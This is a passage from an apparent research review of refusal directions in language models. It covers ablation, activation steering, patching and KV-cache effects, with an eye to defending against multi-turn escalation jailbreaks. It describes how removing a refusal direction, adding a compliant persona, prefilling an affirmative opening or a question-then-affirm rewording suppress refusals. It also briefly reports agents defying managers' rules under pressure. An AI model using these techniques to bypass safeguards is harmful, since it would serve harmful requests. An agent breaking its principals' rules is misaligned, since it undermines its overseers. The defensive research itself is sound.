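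In Gemma-2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were very similar (cosine similarity 0.92), while the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests were nearly orthogonal (0.13). Different samples of prompts from the same category usually gave almost the same direction, with average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the differences between categories.

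Adding these directions nearly eliminated the differences. At high strength, almost any of the 11 made Gemma refuse nearly everything, harmful or benign. The directions differed mainly in the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. With the direction from requests that treat the model as human, all refusals cited Gemma's limitations as an AI, while with the general safety direction, all cited safety or ethics.

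Ablation showed much larger differences. The researchers removed one safety direction and tested each model on 47 prompts per category that it should decline. The table shows how many the models still refused:

| Prompts | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench, four categories of unsafe or inappropriate requests | 0–6% | 2–11% | 0–11% |
| WildGuardMix, harmful requests | 11% | 15% | 2% |
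| XSTest, unsafe requests | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| CoCoNot, safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| CoCoNot, treating the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| CoCoNot, incomplete requests | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| CoCoNot, questions with no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| CoCoNot, unsupported requests | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Joad and colleagues describe the result as near-zero refusal on the SorryBench and WildGuardMix sets, with about 30–50% refusal remaining on the non-safety categories. They conclude that the remaining refusals involve components outside the safety direction. The pattern is clearest in Gemma. Llama still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety prompts, so the direction did not capture all of Llama's safety refusals either.

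The Gemma figures are also the easiest to interpret, because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused before ablation. They used the same prompts for Llama and Qwen without confirming that those models had refused them too. A low figure for either model may therefore partly reflect prompts it would have answered without ablation.

Some of the remaining refusals may not depend on a refusal mechanism. A text model can't transcribe an audio file, for example, and removing a direction won't change that. The classifier can also count a request for clarification as a refusal. But Gemma's refusals in the non-safety categories fell from 100% to between 34% and 45%, so more than half of them depended on the safety direction in some way.

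This distinction matters for conversations because a model may refuse late in a conversation for a different reason than it would at the start. It might call a direct harmful request dangerous, but after eight turns say that the request is unclear or that it can't help further. If ablation doesn't remove these later refusals, the escalation may have changed the model's reason for declining without changing how its safety refusals work. A researcher would need to sort late refusals by reason before treating them as evidence of a second safety mechanism.

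### When ablation fails because of the direction

Joad and colleagues also tested how much ablation depends on the prompts used to find the direction. They pooled the test prompts from all 11 categories, kept those that each model refused, and measured how many refusals were removed by ablating each direction. On Gemma, ablating most single-category directions removed almost no refusals, and the best removed only 14.1%.

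The general safety direction, learned from WildGuardMix, removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. A direction meant to capture roughly the same thing, but learned from another selection of prompts in the same dataset, removed 75.8%.

Directions built from a mixture of all 11 categories did better than most single-category ones, but their results also varied widely. Across five random samples, they removed an average of 45.8% of refusals on Gemma, 37.9% on Llama and 35.0% on Qwen. On Qwen, the individual samples ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. The main text reports 69.5% to 87.1% for the mixed direction, but the appendix lists those figures under other directions, one of which was built from WildGuardMix alone.

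The improvement from mixing categories supports the researchers' view that different refusals share a component. But the variation makes failed ablations harder to interpret, because the researcher may have removed a poorly chosen direction. If a refusal late in a conversation survives ablation, researchers need to show that the same ablation works on the same request in a single prompt. Otherwise, the failure may have nothing to do with the conversation.

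### How refusal training could weaken ablation

Models may also differ in how much of their refusal behaviour lies along one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this difference to the opening words of the refusals used in training.

Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins with the token r. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss on that first token is

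g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score the token r. The term Wp is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves the activation against g, which tends to push it towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for very different harmful requests towards the same vector, whereas more varied openings push them in several directions.

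Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part of that total that lies along the single strongest direction. A stable rank of 1 means all the vectors lie along one line. With a stable rank of 4, the strongest direction accounts for a quarter of the total.

For the first tokens that the model is trained to produce, the stable rank has a simple formula:

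stable rank = 1 / (share of examples that begin with the most common token)

If all refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If they are split equally among four first tokens, it is 4. If one first token accounts for 80% of the refusals, it is 1.25, however varied the other 20% are. A few unusual refusals in the training data therefore have little effect on the stable rank.

This formula describes the training targets, which the activations may not follow exactly. The model's existing predictions and the way gradients pass back through earlier layers can both change the pattern. Labunets derives limits on how much the stable rank can change between layers, then tests the idea on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. More varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks and less effective single-direction ablation, both in an analysis of the existing model and in controlled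 fine-tuning.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model. The changes produced by the training gradients only partly matched the model's refusal activations, so opening words probably don't fully explain refusal.

Still, the result suggests one reason ablation could work less well late in a conversation. A model might learn from some examples to refuse direct requests with "I'm sorry", and from others to end harmful conversations with varied phrases. A direction taken from single prompts might then capture the first kind of refusal much better than the second. Labunets did not test conversations, but comparing the opening words of early and late refusals would be an easy first check.

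## Adding the refusal direction after earlier turns have weakened refusal

Lowet and Kurzeja added the refusal direction throughout live conversations, not only after earlier turns had weakened refusal. Three studies from 2026 come closer to testing a late addition, because the researchers start with a model that isn't refusing and try to make it refuse by editing its activations.

These studies use a change of wording, a change of instruction or a second steering vector in place of earlier conversation turns. They still show how the result depends on the size of the addition, the model's starting state and the layer.

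### A harmful claim split into a question and an answer

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) compares three forms of the same harmful claim. P states it directly, Q turns it into a question, and QA adds an affirmative answer to the question. QA endorses the claim as fully as P does, although neither the question nor the answer asserts it on its own.

They first asked image generators to draw a sign bearing the message. They used 300 prompts whose direct statement had failed to produce an image in an earlier run. When they tried again, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 returned an image for 49 of the direct statements and 130 of the QA versions. In a staged version, the model drew the scene, then added the question, then inserted a check mark. It returned 102 final images, 93 of which endorsed the claim. The staged version is the only part of the study with several steps, and they could not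 intervene on activations there because gpt-image-2 is a closed system.

The causal tests used text prompts on Qwen3.5-VL-27B, an open model with 64 layers. Each prompt contained the whole message, so the "Yes" in QA was not a separate turn. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the QA versions. The tests used only the 13 sets in which the model refused the statement but neither the question nor the QA version.

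Xu and colleagues worked at layer 52, which they had chosen using other prompts. Write z(X) for the activations at that layer over the last 21 positions of prompt X. The difference between the refused and accepted versions is

m = z(P) − z(QA)

Adding all of m to QA replaces QA's activations at those positions with P's. To find out which part of m matters, they split it into a question-aligned part, which lies along the line between the activations for Q and P, and a remainder at right angles to that line. They also used 64 separate scenes to compute a refusal direction r, the difference between the average activations on refused and accepted inputs.

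| Starting prompt | What the researchers added | Refusals restored |
|---|---|---|
| QA | All of m | 12 of 13 |
| QA | The question-aligned part | 11 of 13 |
| QA | The question-aligned part, without its component along r | 1 of 13 |
| QA | The remainder of m | 0 of 13 |
| Q | The question-aligned part | 0 of 13 |
| Q | The question-aligned part, plus the missing displacement along r | 11 of 13 |
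| Q | The question-aligned part, plus a random displacement of the same size | 1 of 13 |

The first row is weak evidence by itself because *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), another single-prompt study, found that swapping in activations from a benign prompt also restored refusal. The third row is much more informative because removing the component along r at only the last two positions eliminated nearly all the restored refusals.

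### Why the same addition works on QA and fails on Q

An example shows how the starting point could produce this pattern. Suppose the projection along r is 10 for P and 0 for Q, and the model refuses when the projection is above 8. In 105 further samples, the affirmative answer recovered 63% of the drop caused by the question, so let QA have a projection of 6.3.

QA needs an addition of 3.7 to match P. The same addition raises Q only to 3.7, which is below QA's starting value, and the model still complies. The extra displacement along r in the table supplies the other 6.3 that Q needs to reach 10.

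Adding a fixed amount of the refusal direction could restore refusal after two turns of an escalating attack but fail after eight, as in the earlier many-shot example. Bullwinkel and colleagues found evidence that Crescendo keeps the model's representations in a "benign" region, which suggests that activation along the refusal direction could be quite low before steering.

The 13 cases don't support a much stronger conclusion. The gap between 11 and 1 is too large to put down to chance, but a 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 13 runs from about 55% to 98%. The selection of cases also favours success. In each case, a small change of wording was enough to switch the model from refusing to complying, so many of them probably lie close to the boundary between the two. An escalation may take the model much further from that boundary.

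The experiment also differs from ordinary activation addition. Xu and colleagues built the correction for each case from the model's own activations on the refused version of that prompt, and they never added r alone. Because questions lowered refusal, the refused inputs used to compute r probably included more statements than the accepted ones, so r may partly capture the difference between statements and questions.

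In a test closer to a usable defence, they averaged m over the 13 cases and added this fixed correction to new QA prompts. It restored refusal in 11 of 15, while random directions of the same size restored it in at most 2. It also caused 2 new refusals among 26 benign prompts. This is promising, but with so few benign prompts, the true rate of new refusals could be as high as 25%. The correction also came from examples of the same trick it was meant to stop, so a direction from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts might do worse.

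### Setting the dose by the starting point

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found the same dependence on starting point across a wider range of attacks. They studied single-prompt jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The further a prompt lay from refusal along the refusal direction, the more of the direction they had to add before the model refused. The relationship was almost linear, so they set the dose separately for each prompt:

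λ = w·p + b

Here p is the prompt's position along the refusal direction, and they fitted w and b to harmful prompts that the model had answered.

Harmless prompts can also lie far from refusal, so this rule alone would give them large doses and make the model refuse them. To prevent this, the method adds a second direction, based on harmfulness, that pushes harmless prompts back towards compliance. With both directions, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 41% to 92% on Qwen and from 30% to 86% on Gemma. Compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen but rose from 86% to 93% on Gemma.

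After an escalation, the method would depend heavily on the harmfulness direction. An attack and a harmless conversation on the same subject could have the same p, and the method would then add the same amount of refusal to both. Only the harmfulness direction could distinguish them, and directions found on single prompts may be unreliable by that point.

Another option is to set the refusal component to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) proposes this method:

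h′ = h − (component of h along r) + α₀r + αr

The term α₀r restores the average component found in reference prompts without the behaviour, and α sets how far above that average the result is. In the earlier example, setting the projection to 10 would restore refusal for both Q and QA, but it would also give every harmless conversation a projection of 10. Only the rest of the activation, or a trigger that controls when to intervene, could then separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

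Even a fixed addition may be reasonably selective at some strengths. In single-prompt tests in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Qwen3-8B refused more jailbreaks as the defence's direction was added at greater strength (α). False refusals stayed near zero up to α = 5, then reached about 21% at the strongest setting.

Steering more strongly also can't always make up for a poor direction. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built directions from seven safety datasets and tried a range of strengths on every prompt. They measured how often at least one strength changed the model's behaviour, either making it comply with a harmful prompt or making it refuse a harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average over the two tasks ranged from 67% to 96%, depending on the dataset. If no strength of one direction restores refusal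 in a conversation, another direction still may.

### Releasing an answer is easier than restoring refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether turning refusal on takes a wider edit than turning it off. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct simple questions with two options, A and B. The prompt told the model to choose one in the answering run, and to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output "REFUSE" in the refusing run.

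They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They copied activations from the answering run into the refusing run to make the model answer, and in the opposite direction to restore refusal. Both runs had the same number of tokens, so the positions matched.

Copying the activation at only the last position, at layer 22 or 26, made the model give the correct answer every time, although half the outputs also contained refusal wording. The reverse edit produced no refusals at any of the three layers tested, but it cut the answer rate from 100% to 50% at layer 16, 34% at layer 22 and zero at layer 26.

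Liu and colleagues also measured the model's internal preference for the correct option over the wrong one. The edit that released an answer raised this score to 1.00, and the reverse edit left it at 0.50. They take the difference as evidence that refusal is harder to restore, but the refusing run also scores 0.50 without any edit. The generated text is better evidence because this score can't distinguish a failed restoration from a complete one.

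Refusal returned when they copied more positions at layer 16:

| Positions copied from the refusing run | Answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

The last three positions are template tokens that open the model's turn. The reversal at four positions shows that editing more positions doesn't necessarily work better. The reversal is unexplained, though Liu and colleagues suggest that the copied positions may interfere with one another.

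A control experiment replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to choose the wrong option. Editing a single position could then switch the model's choice in either direction. So overriding an instruction is not always harder in one direction, and something about refusal seems to require editing more than one position, at least in this setup.

They also tested a fixed vector, the average difference between the refusing and answering runs. At layer 16, adding half of this vector reduced correct answers from 100% to zero, but the refusal rate reached 84% only when they added twice the vector. At strengths between these, the model could stop answering without refusing properly, which would lower the success rate in an attack test without restoring refusal.

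This study uses harmless questions in a single turn, with no successful attack, and the model refuses only because the prompt tells it to. In the answering run, the model had no reason to refuse, so nothing had weakened its refusal. Still, the result suggests that an edit at a single position could be too narrow to restore refusal after an escalation, even when the direction is right.

A smaller test used 66 harmful writing requests, mostly for speeches and discussion threads. Copying activations from refusing runs restored refusal in 45% of cases at layer 16, but in only 2% at layer 22 and none at layer 26. Patching in the opposite direction produced an answer in about 60% of cases at all three layers. This test is closer to ordinary safety refusals than the larger one, but it included only requests that gave stable answers and refusals before patching.

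### When a compliant persona suppresses refusal

In the third study, a steering vector replaces the attack. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations when the models were told to answer everything fully and when they were told to be evasive. They added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models answered 313 harmful single prompts. They also added the refusal direction in the same run, either before or after layer 20.

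The table shows the refusal rate and a leakage score, which is GPT-4o's rating from 0 to 3 of how much useful harmful information an answer gave.

| Intervention | Llama refusals | Llama leakage | Qwen refusals | Qwen leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.05 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Persona | 1.6% | 0.61 | 31.9% | 0.99 |
| Persona, refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 0.01 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
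| Persona, refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 0.65 | 69.6% | 0.60 |
| Persona, refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 0.22 | 70.0% | 0.48 |

Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 did not restore refusal in Llama or Qwen. Adding it at layer 22 restored refusal partially in Llama and fully in Qwen. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still forms a refusal signal under the persona, but the persona stops later layers from expressing it.

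This result is partly a consequence of the experimental design. The persona vector is added at layer 20, so a refusal signal added at layer 14 has to pass through that layer, while one added at layer 22 does not. Direct cancellation explains little of the failure, because the two directions are close to orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen). The persona vector may instead change how later layers respond to the refusal signal.

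The early addition also seems to reduce refusal in a way that the persona component doesn't fully explain. Removing that component at layer 22 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 85.9%, but when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14, the rate was only 31.9%. The early and late additions may also differ in size. Zhong and Li scaled each addition to a reference vector from the same layer, and the related persona vector grows with depth, so the later additions were probably larger.

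The ranking by leakage score is almost the opposite. The layer 14 addition brought leakage close to zero in both models without restoring refusal, while the layer 22 addition restored many refusals in Llama but left leakage slightly higher than with the persona alone. An attack judge that checks for useful harmful content might therefore count the layer 14 addition as a success.

Zhong and Li's strongest evidence that the persona is responsible comes from removing it. Removing it at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but this was immediately after the persona was added, so it mostly undid the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test because two layers have already processed the persona. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left the refusal rate at 1.6%. Removing the persona at layer 18 also had no effect, as expected, because it had not yet been added.

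An escalation might create something like this persona over several turns, as the model keeps agreeing to requests. If so, removing the persona component could restore refusal where adding the refusal direction does not. But adding a vector at one layer is a much simpler change than a conversation, whose earlier tokens influence the final answer at every layer. Zhong and Li did not measure whether successful escalations move activations along the persona direction.

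### Why a failed addition may come from the layer

A direction can separate two kinds of prompt at a layer even when adding it there doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports cases in which a concept is present at a layer but is not aligned with the model's output, so steering has no effect. The layer where harmful and harmless prompts separate best may therefore be a poor place to add the refusal direction.

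The most effective layer also depends on the kind of edit. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhong and Li restored refusal by adding the direction at layer 22, but Liu and colleagues restored almost none when they patched activations at the same layer on harmful writing requests. One possible reason is that they edited different tokens. Zhong and Li's addition applies to every position the model processes, so it can keep pushing towards refusal as the model writes its answer. Liu and colleagues patched only activations from before the answer began, and few of the model's 28 layers remain after layer 22 to carry that change to later tokens. Neither team tested this explanation.

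Xu and colleagues' edit also ended before the answer began, yet it worked at layer 52 of 64. It covered 21 positions, which may have made up for the late layer. When they copied activations at only the last two positions, testing every layer, the copying had almost no effect on the first word of the answer up to layer 24. The effect grew through the later layers and levelled off from about layer 51. A failure at an early layer of that model would therefore have been little evidence of whether the refusal signal could work.

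The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' results for larger models. Adding or removing their average vector had no effect in Qwen2.5-32B, and they take this as evidence that a clear refusal direction need not control refusal. But they tested the vector only at layers 16, 22 and 26 of a 64-layer model. Patching whole activations had no effect at those layers either, and released the hidden answer only at layers 40 to 58, so the vector might also have worked at those later layers.

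If one attempt at adding the refusal direction fails to restore refusal in an escalating conversation, there are at least three possible explanations. The added vector may be too small to offset the effect of the earlier turns, it may be added at a layer before those turns take effect, or it may be added at too few token positions. To tell these apart, researchers would need to vary the size, layer and positions on the same replayed conversation, and confirm that each setting can produce refusal on a single prompt.

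Even if the refusal direction is added in the right place, text that the addition leaves unchanged may counteract it. If researchers add the direction only from the final request onwards, the model can still attend to its earlier compliant replies as it writes. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that a model's own written reasoning can partly counteract refusal steering.

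## When text already in the context carries the decision to comply

Two experiments separate the effect of text already in the context, such as a model's earlier compliant replies, from the effect of steering. Both use single prompts, so they are evidence about multi-turn attacks only by analogy.

### Steering against the model's own reasoning

*Beyond a Single Direction*, by Yang, Meier and colleagues, studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that the model normally refuses. They subtracted the refusal direction to make the model comply. Between runs, they changed what happened to the written reasoning:

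| Reasoning in the context | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Away from refusal | 39% |
| Removed | Away from refusal | 70% |
| Rewritten by the steered model | Away from refusal | 94% |
| Rewritten by the steered model, then reused | None | 48% |

If the original reasoning is held fixed, steering can change how the model processes that reasoning and what it answers, but not the reasoning text itself. In the paper's example of a refusal, that text ends with a plan to decline. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning did only slightly better, at 43%, than one taken from the end of the request.

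Removing the reasoning takes the opposing text away, and compliance rises by 31 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning actively reinforces refusal. That is likely, but they report no unsteered run with the reasoning removed. If the model refuses less often without reasoning even when it isn't steered, some of the 31-point rise is unrelated to the steering.

When the steered model writes new reasoning, steering can change both the reasoning and how the model answers after reading it. Reusing that reasoning without steering isolates the effect of the text. The text alone produced compliance on 48% of requests, about half the rate with text and steering together.

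The two effects also seem to reinforce each other. Even if steering and compliant text worked on entirely different requests, together they would account for only 39 + 48 = 87 of the 100, so at least seven of the 94 needed both. This calculation is rough because the steering figures come from the best layer in each condition, and those layers may differ.

The scores come from a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test answers. Errors of that size could shift each figure by several points but are unlikely to explain the gap between 39% and 94%. Yang and colleagues tested only one model, which is a bigger limitation. They also steered towards compliance against text that favoured refusal. A defence has to do the reverse, and Liu and colleagues found refusal harder to restore than to remove.

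### Steering against a supplied opening

Kwon started the model's answer with a short affirmative phrase and let the model continue. This tests the case that matters for defence, in which text already in the context leads the model to comply. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the study's main model, the phrase cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Kwon blocked attention to the supplied words while the model wrote the early part of its answer, to test whether the model keeps relying on them. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%, and blocking attention to the supplied words later in the answer had almost no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a similar masking test on Crescendo but did not measure refusal.

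The block had a similar effect on the base version of the model, which has no safety training, cutting the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%. So the supplied words seem to work mainly through a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. If earlier replies in a conversation work the same way, they can keep the model compliant without suppressing a safety mechanism.

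Kwon then added a harmfulness direction at different positions while the attack was in place. In one set of runs with 60 requests, the location made a very large difference:

| Where the direction was added | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Supplied words and the early part of the answer | 57% |
| Supplied words and the start of the answer only | 10% |
| Early part of the answer, without the supplied words | 0–3% |
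| Second half of the answer | 5% |

Adding the direction only to newly written tokens failed, and this was the closest test in either study to steering just the current reply. To work, the addition had to cover the compliant text already in the context and continue into the new text.

The effect also depended on the wording of the opening. At the same strength, the addition raised refusal to 86% after a one-word opening, but to no more than 12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed answer. This suggests several turns of explicit compliance could be much harder to overcome than a single polite agreement.

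### Restoring refusal without refusing everything

Applying the intervention to more of the context also makes it less selective. With the layer and strength fixed, the model refused 48% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones when the harmfulness direction was added throughout the answer, including the supplied words. Adding it to the user's prompt as well raised these rates to 58% and 40%. According to Kwon, refusals of harmless requests jumped because the addition makes the prompts themselves look harmful to the model.

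A random vector of the same size also brought back 14% of refusals on average, so not all of the 48% is specific to harmfulness. In a wider search over layers and strengths, the best settings raised refusal of harmful requests to 71–83%, but with those settings the model also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent on whether this search steered the prompt as well as the answer.

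Kwon also looked for a direction that tracks the decision to refuse or comply, separately from harmfulness. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Kwon took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the refuse-or-comply direction, but it restored essentially no refusals under the full attack.

Directions of this kind also predicted the decision poorly. The best one across all layers and the first few positions had an AUROC of 0.727, while a linear probe trained on the full activations reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread across many dimensions and that no single direction captures it.

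That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A linear probe also scores an activation by projecting it onto one direction, trained to separate the two groups. The result therefore shows that the difference between averages is not the best direction for reading the decision, at least in this model, but not that reading it takes several directions. In SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, the probe did slightly worse than the difference between averages.

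A different vector worked much better for steering. Kwon averaged the model's activations over the early part of its normal refusals, subtracted the average over answers that followed the supplied opening, and added the difference during the attack. On 100 new requests, this restored refusal in 74% of cases, while a random vector of the same size never did. In a related run, refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

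As Kwon describes it, this is also a single fixed vector, but it comes from answers, where the model is already refusing or complying, while the harmfulness direction comes from prompts. A single-prompt direction may therefore fail against compliant text partly because of where researchers measured it. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the vector was also added at the supplied words, so it may not show that steering can succeed without being applied to the compliant text.

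### Why the monitor's success may not carry over

Kwon had more success using the harmfulness signal as a monitor. A probe at the end of the user's request flagged every attacked request and none of the ordinary instructions.

The perfect score partly follows from the design of the attack. The supplied words come after the request, so they can't change the activations that the monitor reads. In an escalation, the earlier replies come before the final request, so they can change how the model represents it and therefore the activations that the monitor reads.

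The monitor's accuracy also depends on the kind of request. It wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. Its average score for XSTest's unsafe requests was 0.49, just under the 0.5 needed to flag a request.

The main experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the steering results come from the smallest. The attack was weaker on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving refusal at 24%. Blocking that model's attention to the supplied words still reduced harmful content but did not clearly increase refusal.

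### What a chat model stores between turns

When researchers steer only the current reply, they leave the earlier words as they were, and they also leave the model's stored record of those words. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this record, called the key-value cache. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token it processes and keeps them. A new token produces a query, and its match with each stored key determines how much of the corresponding value it takes in. For one attention head, the new token t receives

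Σₛ aₜₛvₛ, where aₜₛ is proportional to exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d)

Here s runs over the tokens up to and including t. The vectors q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is their dimension.

Suppose steering starts with the current reply, after token T. It changes the queries, keys and values of tokens after T, but the keys and values of earlier replies stay the same. The model may pay more or less attention to an earlier reply, but the information it can retrieve from that reply has not changed.

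Chat systems often keep the keys and values from earlier turns by default. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes how a system can reuse them and compute only the new tokens, which saves a great deal of computation. If a defence switched on in the middle of such a conversation, the model would still use the keys and values computed without steering in earlier turns.

A researcher can steer more of the conversation in two ways:

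- Process the whole transcript again with steering on. This changes the keys and values of the earlier replies at layers after the edit, but not their words.
- Steer the model live from the first turn. This can change the words as well, because the model may write different replies.

The run with fixed reasoning in *Beyond a Single Direction* probably resembles reprocessing a transcript. The paper describes adding the vector at all token positions, which would include the old reasoning. If so, the 39% result suggests that changing the activations stored for a text does not fully cancel the influence of its words.

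### Steering one turn or every turn

*From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) has the most direct comparison of steering schedules, although it tested empathy rather than refusal. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B in an early turn, a later turn, both or neither, and people rated the replies out of 5. The overall scores were 3.44 with both turns steered, 3.37 with only the early turn, 3.16 with only the later turn and 3.08 with neither.

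This order fits the idea that an early steered reply influences later ones. Chebrolu and colleagues suggest that the behaviour carries forward as the model attends to its earlier text. None of the differences was statistically significant, though, with only 10 to 38 ratings per condition. The share of replies with positive sentiment, one of their automatic measures, was also about the same whether they steered every turn or none.

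Steering every turn can damage the history that later turns depend on. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards various concepts over 20 turns, keeping the cache throughout. When the steering direction was the ordinary difference between average activations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a method that first filtered out unrelated variation, the share fell only from 93% to 80%.

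*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Under one steering method, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine.

Steering can also weaken over a conversation without obvious damage. *DIAL* (2026) steered every token through ten turns, and from the second turn on, the steered model scored 0.65 points lower than it did on the same requests asked alone.

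### When the earlier replies are refusals

If steering makes the model refuse early, the refusal becomes part of the context and may make later refusals more likely. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests, both directly and after an earlier exchange. Out of 400 attempts in each condition, the models complied with 301 when asked directly, 324 after an accepted request and 231 after a refused one.

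An earlier refusal lowered compliance by 70 cases, while an earlier acceptance raised it by only 23. Direct compliance was already about 75%, which left less room for an increase, but the effect of a past refusal is still clear. Outright refusals rose only from 9 to 35, so much of the drop came from replies that neither refused nor fully complied. Compliance with benign requests also fell, which suggests that a refusal in the history makes models more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm.

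*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a much larger gap from multilingual red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. This comparison is observational, and conversations that begin with a refusal may contain more blatant requests, so the gap probably overstates how much the refusal itself protects the model.

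How a model reached its earlier position may also matter. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a DeepSeek agent resisted a manager's order on the second turn 25% of the time if it had faced no pressure on the first, and 95% of the time if it had already resisted verbal pressure from a manager. Violations could also persist. A Kimi agent corrected itself after a neutral question 62% of the time, but only 20% of the time if an employee's argument about cost had led it to break the rule.

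### Predictions for replayed and live tests

These analogues suggest that replayed and live tests of refusal steering should give different results. The predictions below are inferences, because none of the studies above compares these schedules in an escalation attack.

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, with the refusal direction added only to the last reply | Least refusal restored, especially after long or explicit compliance | The earlier words and their stored keys and values stay the same |
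| Replay, with the direction added throughout | More refusal, but also more false refusals in harmless conversations | The stored keys and values change, but the words do not |
| Live, with steering from the first turn and refusals left in the conversation | Largest fall in attack success, some of which may last after steering stops | The model can build up a history of refusals |
| Live, with an attacker who deletes refused turns | Smaller fall in attack success | Mostly compliant replies remain |

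The last row matters because Crescendo normally backtracks after a refusal, which deletes the refusal from the conversation. Steering may make the model refuse at turn two, but that refusal won't be in the context at turn three. This could be another reason, besides the extra attempts, why Lowet and Kurzeja's steering stopped so few Crescendo attacks even though they steered from the first turn. Running the same attack with and without deletion, and with the same number of attempts, would show how much the missing refusals matter.

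Ablation tests that replay a transcript have the opposite problem. A conversation in which the model still refuses at turn eight may also contain refusals from turns five and six. If the researcher removes the refusal direction and replays the transcript, those earlier refusals stay in the context, much as the original reasoning did in Yang and colleagues' work. The model could then refuse again because it is continuing the pattern.

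That would still be evidence that something other than the refusal direction can produce a refusal. But the cause might be a general tendency to stay consistent with earlier text rather than a second way of responding to harm. Replacing the earlier refusals with neutral replies before the replay would help distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could also measure the effect of the text by itself, as Yang and colleagues did with reused reasoning. They would steer a model through the first seven turns of an attack, switch steering off, and have it reprocess the transcript from scratch before answering the eighth request. If it refused more often than it did after a transcript from an unsteered model, the difference would come from the text. Repeating the test with the steered cache kept would show how much the stored keys and values add. The attacker's messages may differ between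 the two transcripts, so the final request should be identical in both.

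## What partial transfer shows about functional completeness

Steering with a direction or feature found on single prompts has stopped most single-prompt attacks but far fewer multi-turn escalations. The direction or feature may be only part of the refusal mechanism, or it may be the complete mechanism but receive too weak a signal late in a conversation. Interpretability researchers have formal criteria for whether a proposed mechanism is complete, which help identify experiments that could distinguish between these possibilities.

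### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed the criteria while studying how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. They proposed that a circuit of 26 attention heads is mainly responsible for this behavior.

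They tested the circuit by knocking out other parts of the model, which means replacing each part's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. Let F(C) be the model's average score with everything outside the circuit C knocked out. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. M is the whole model, and C − K is the circuit without the parts in K. The criteria are:

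- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
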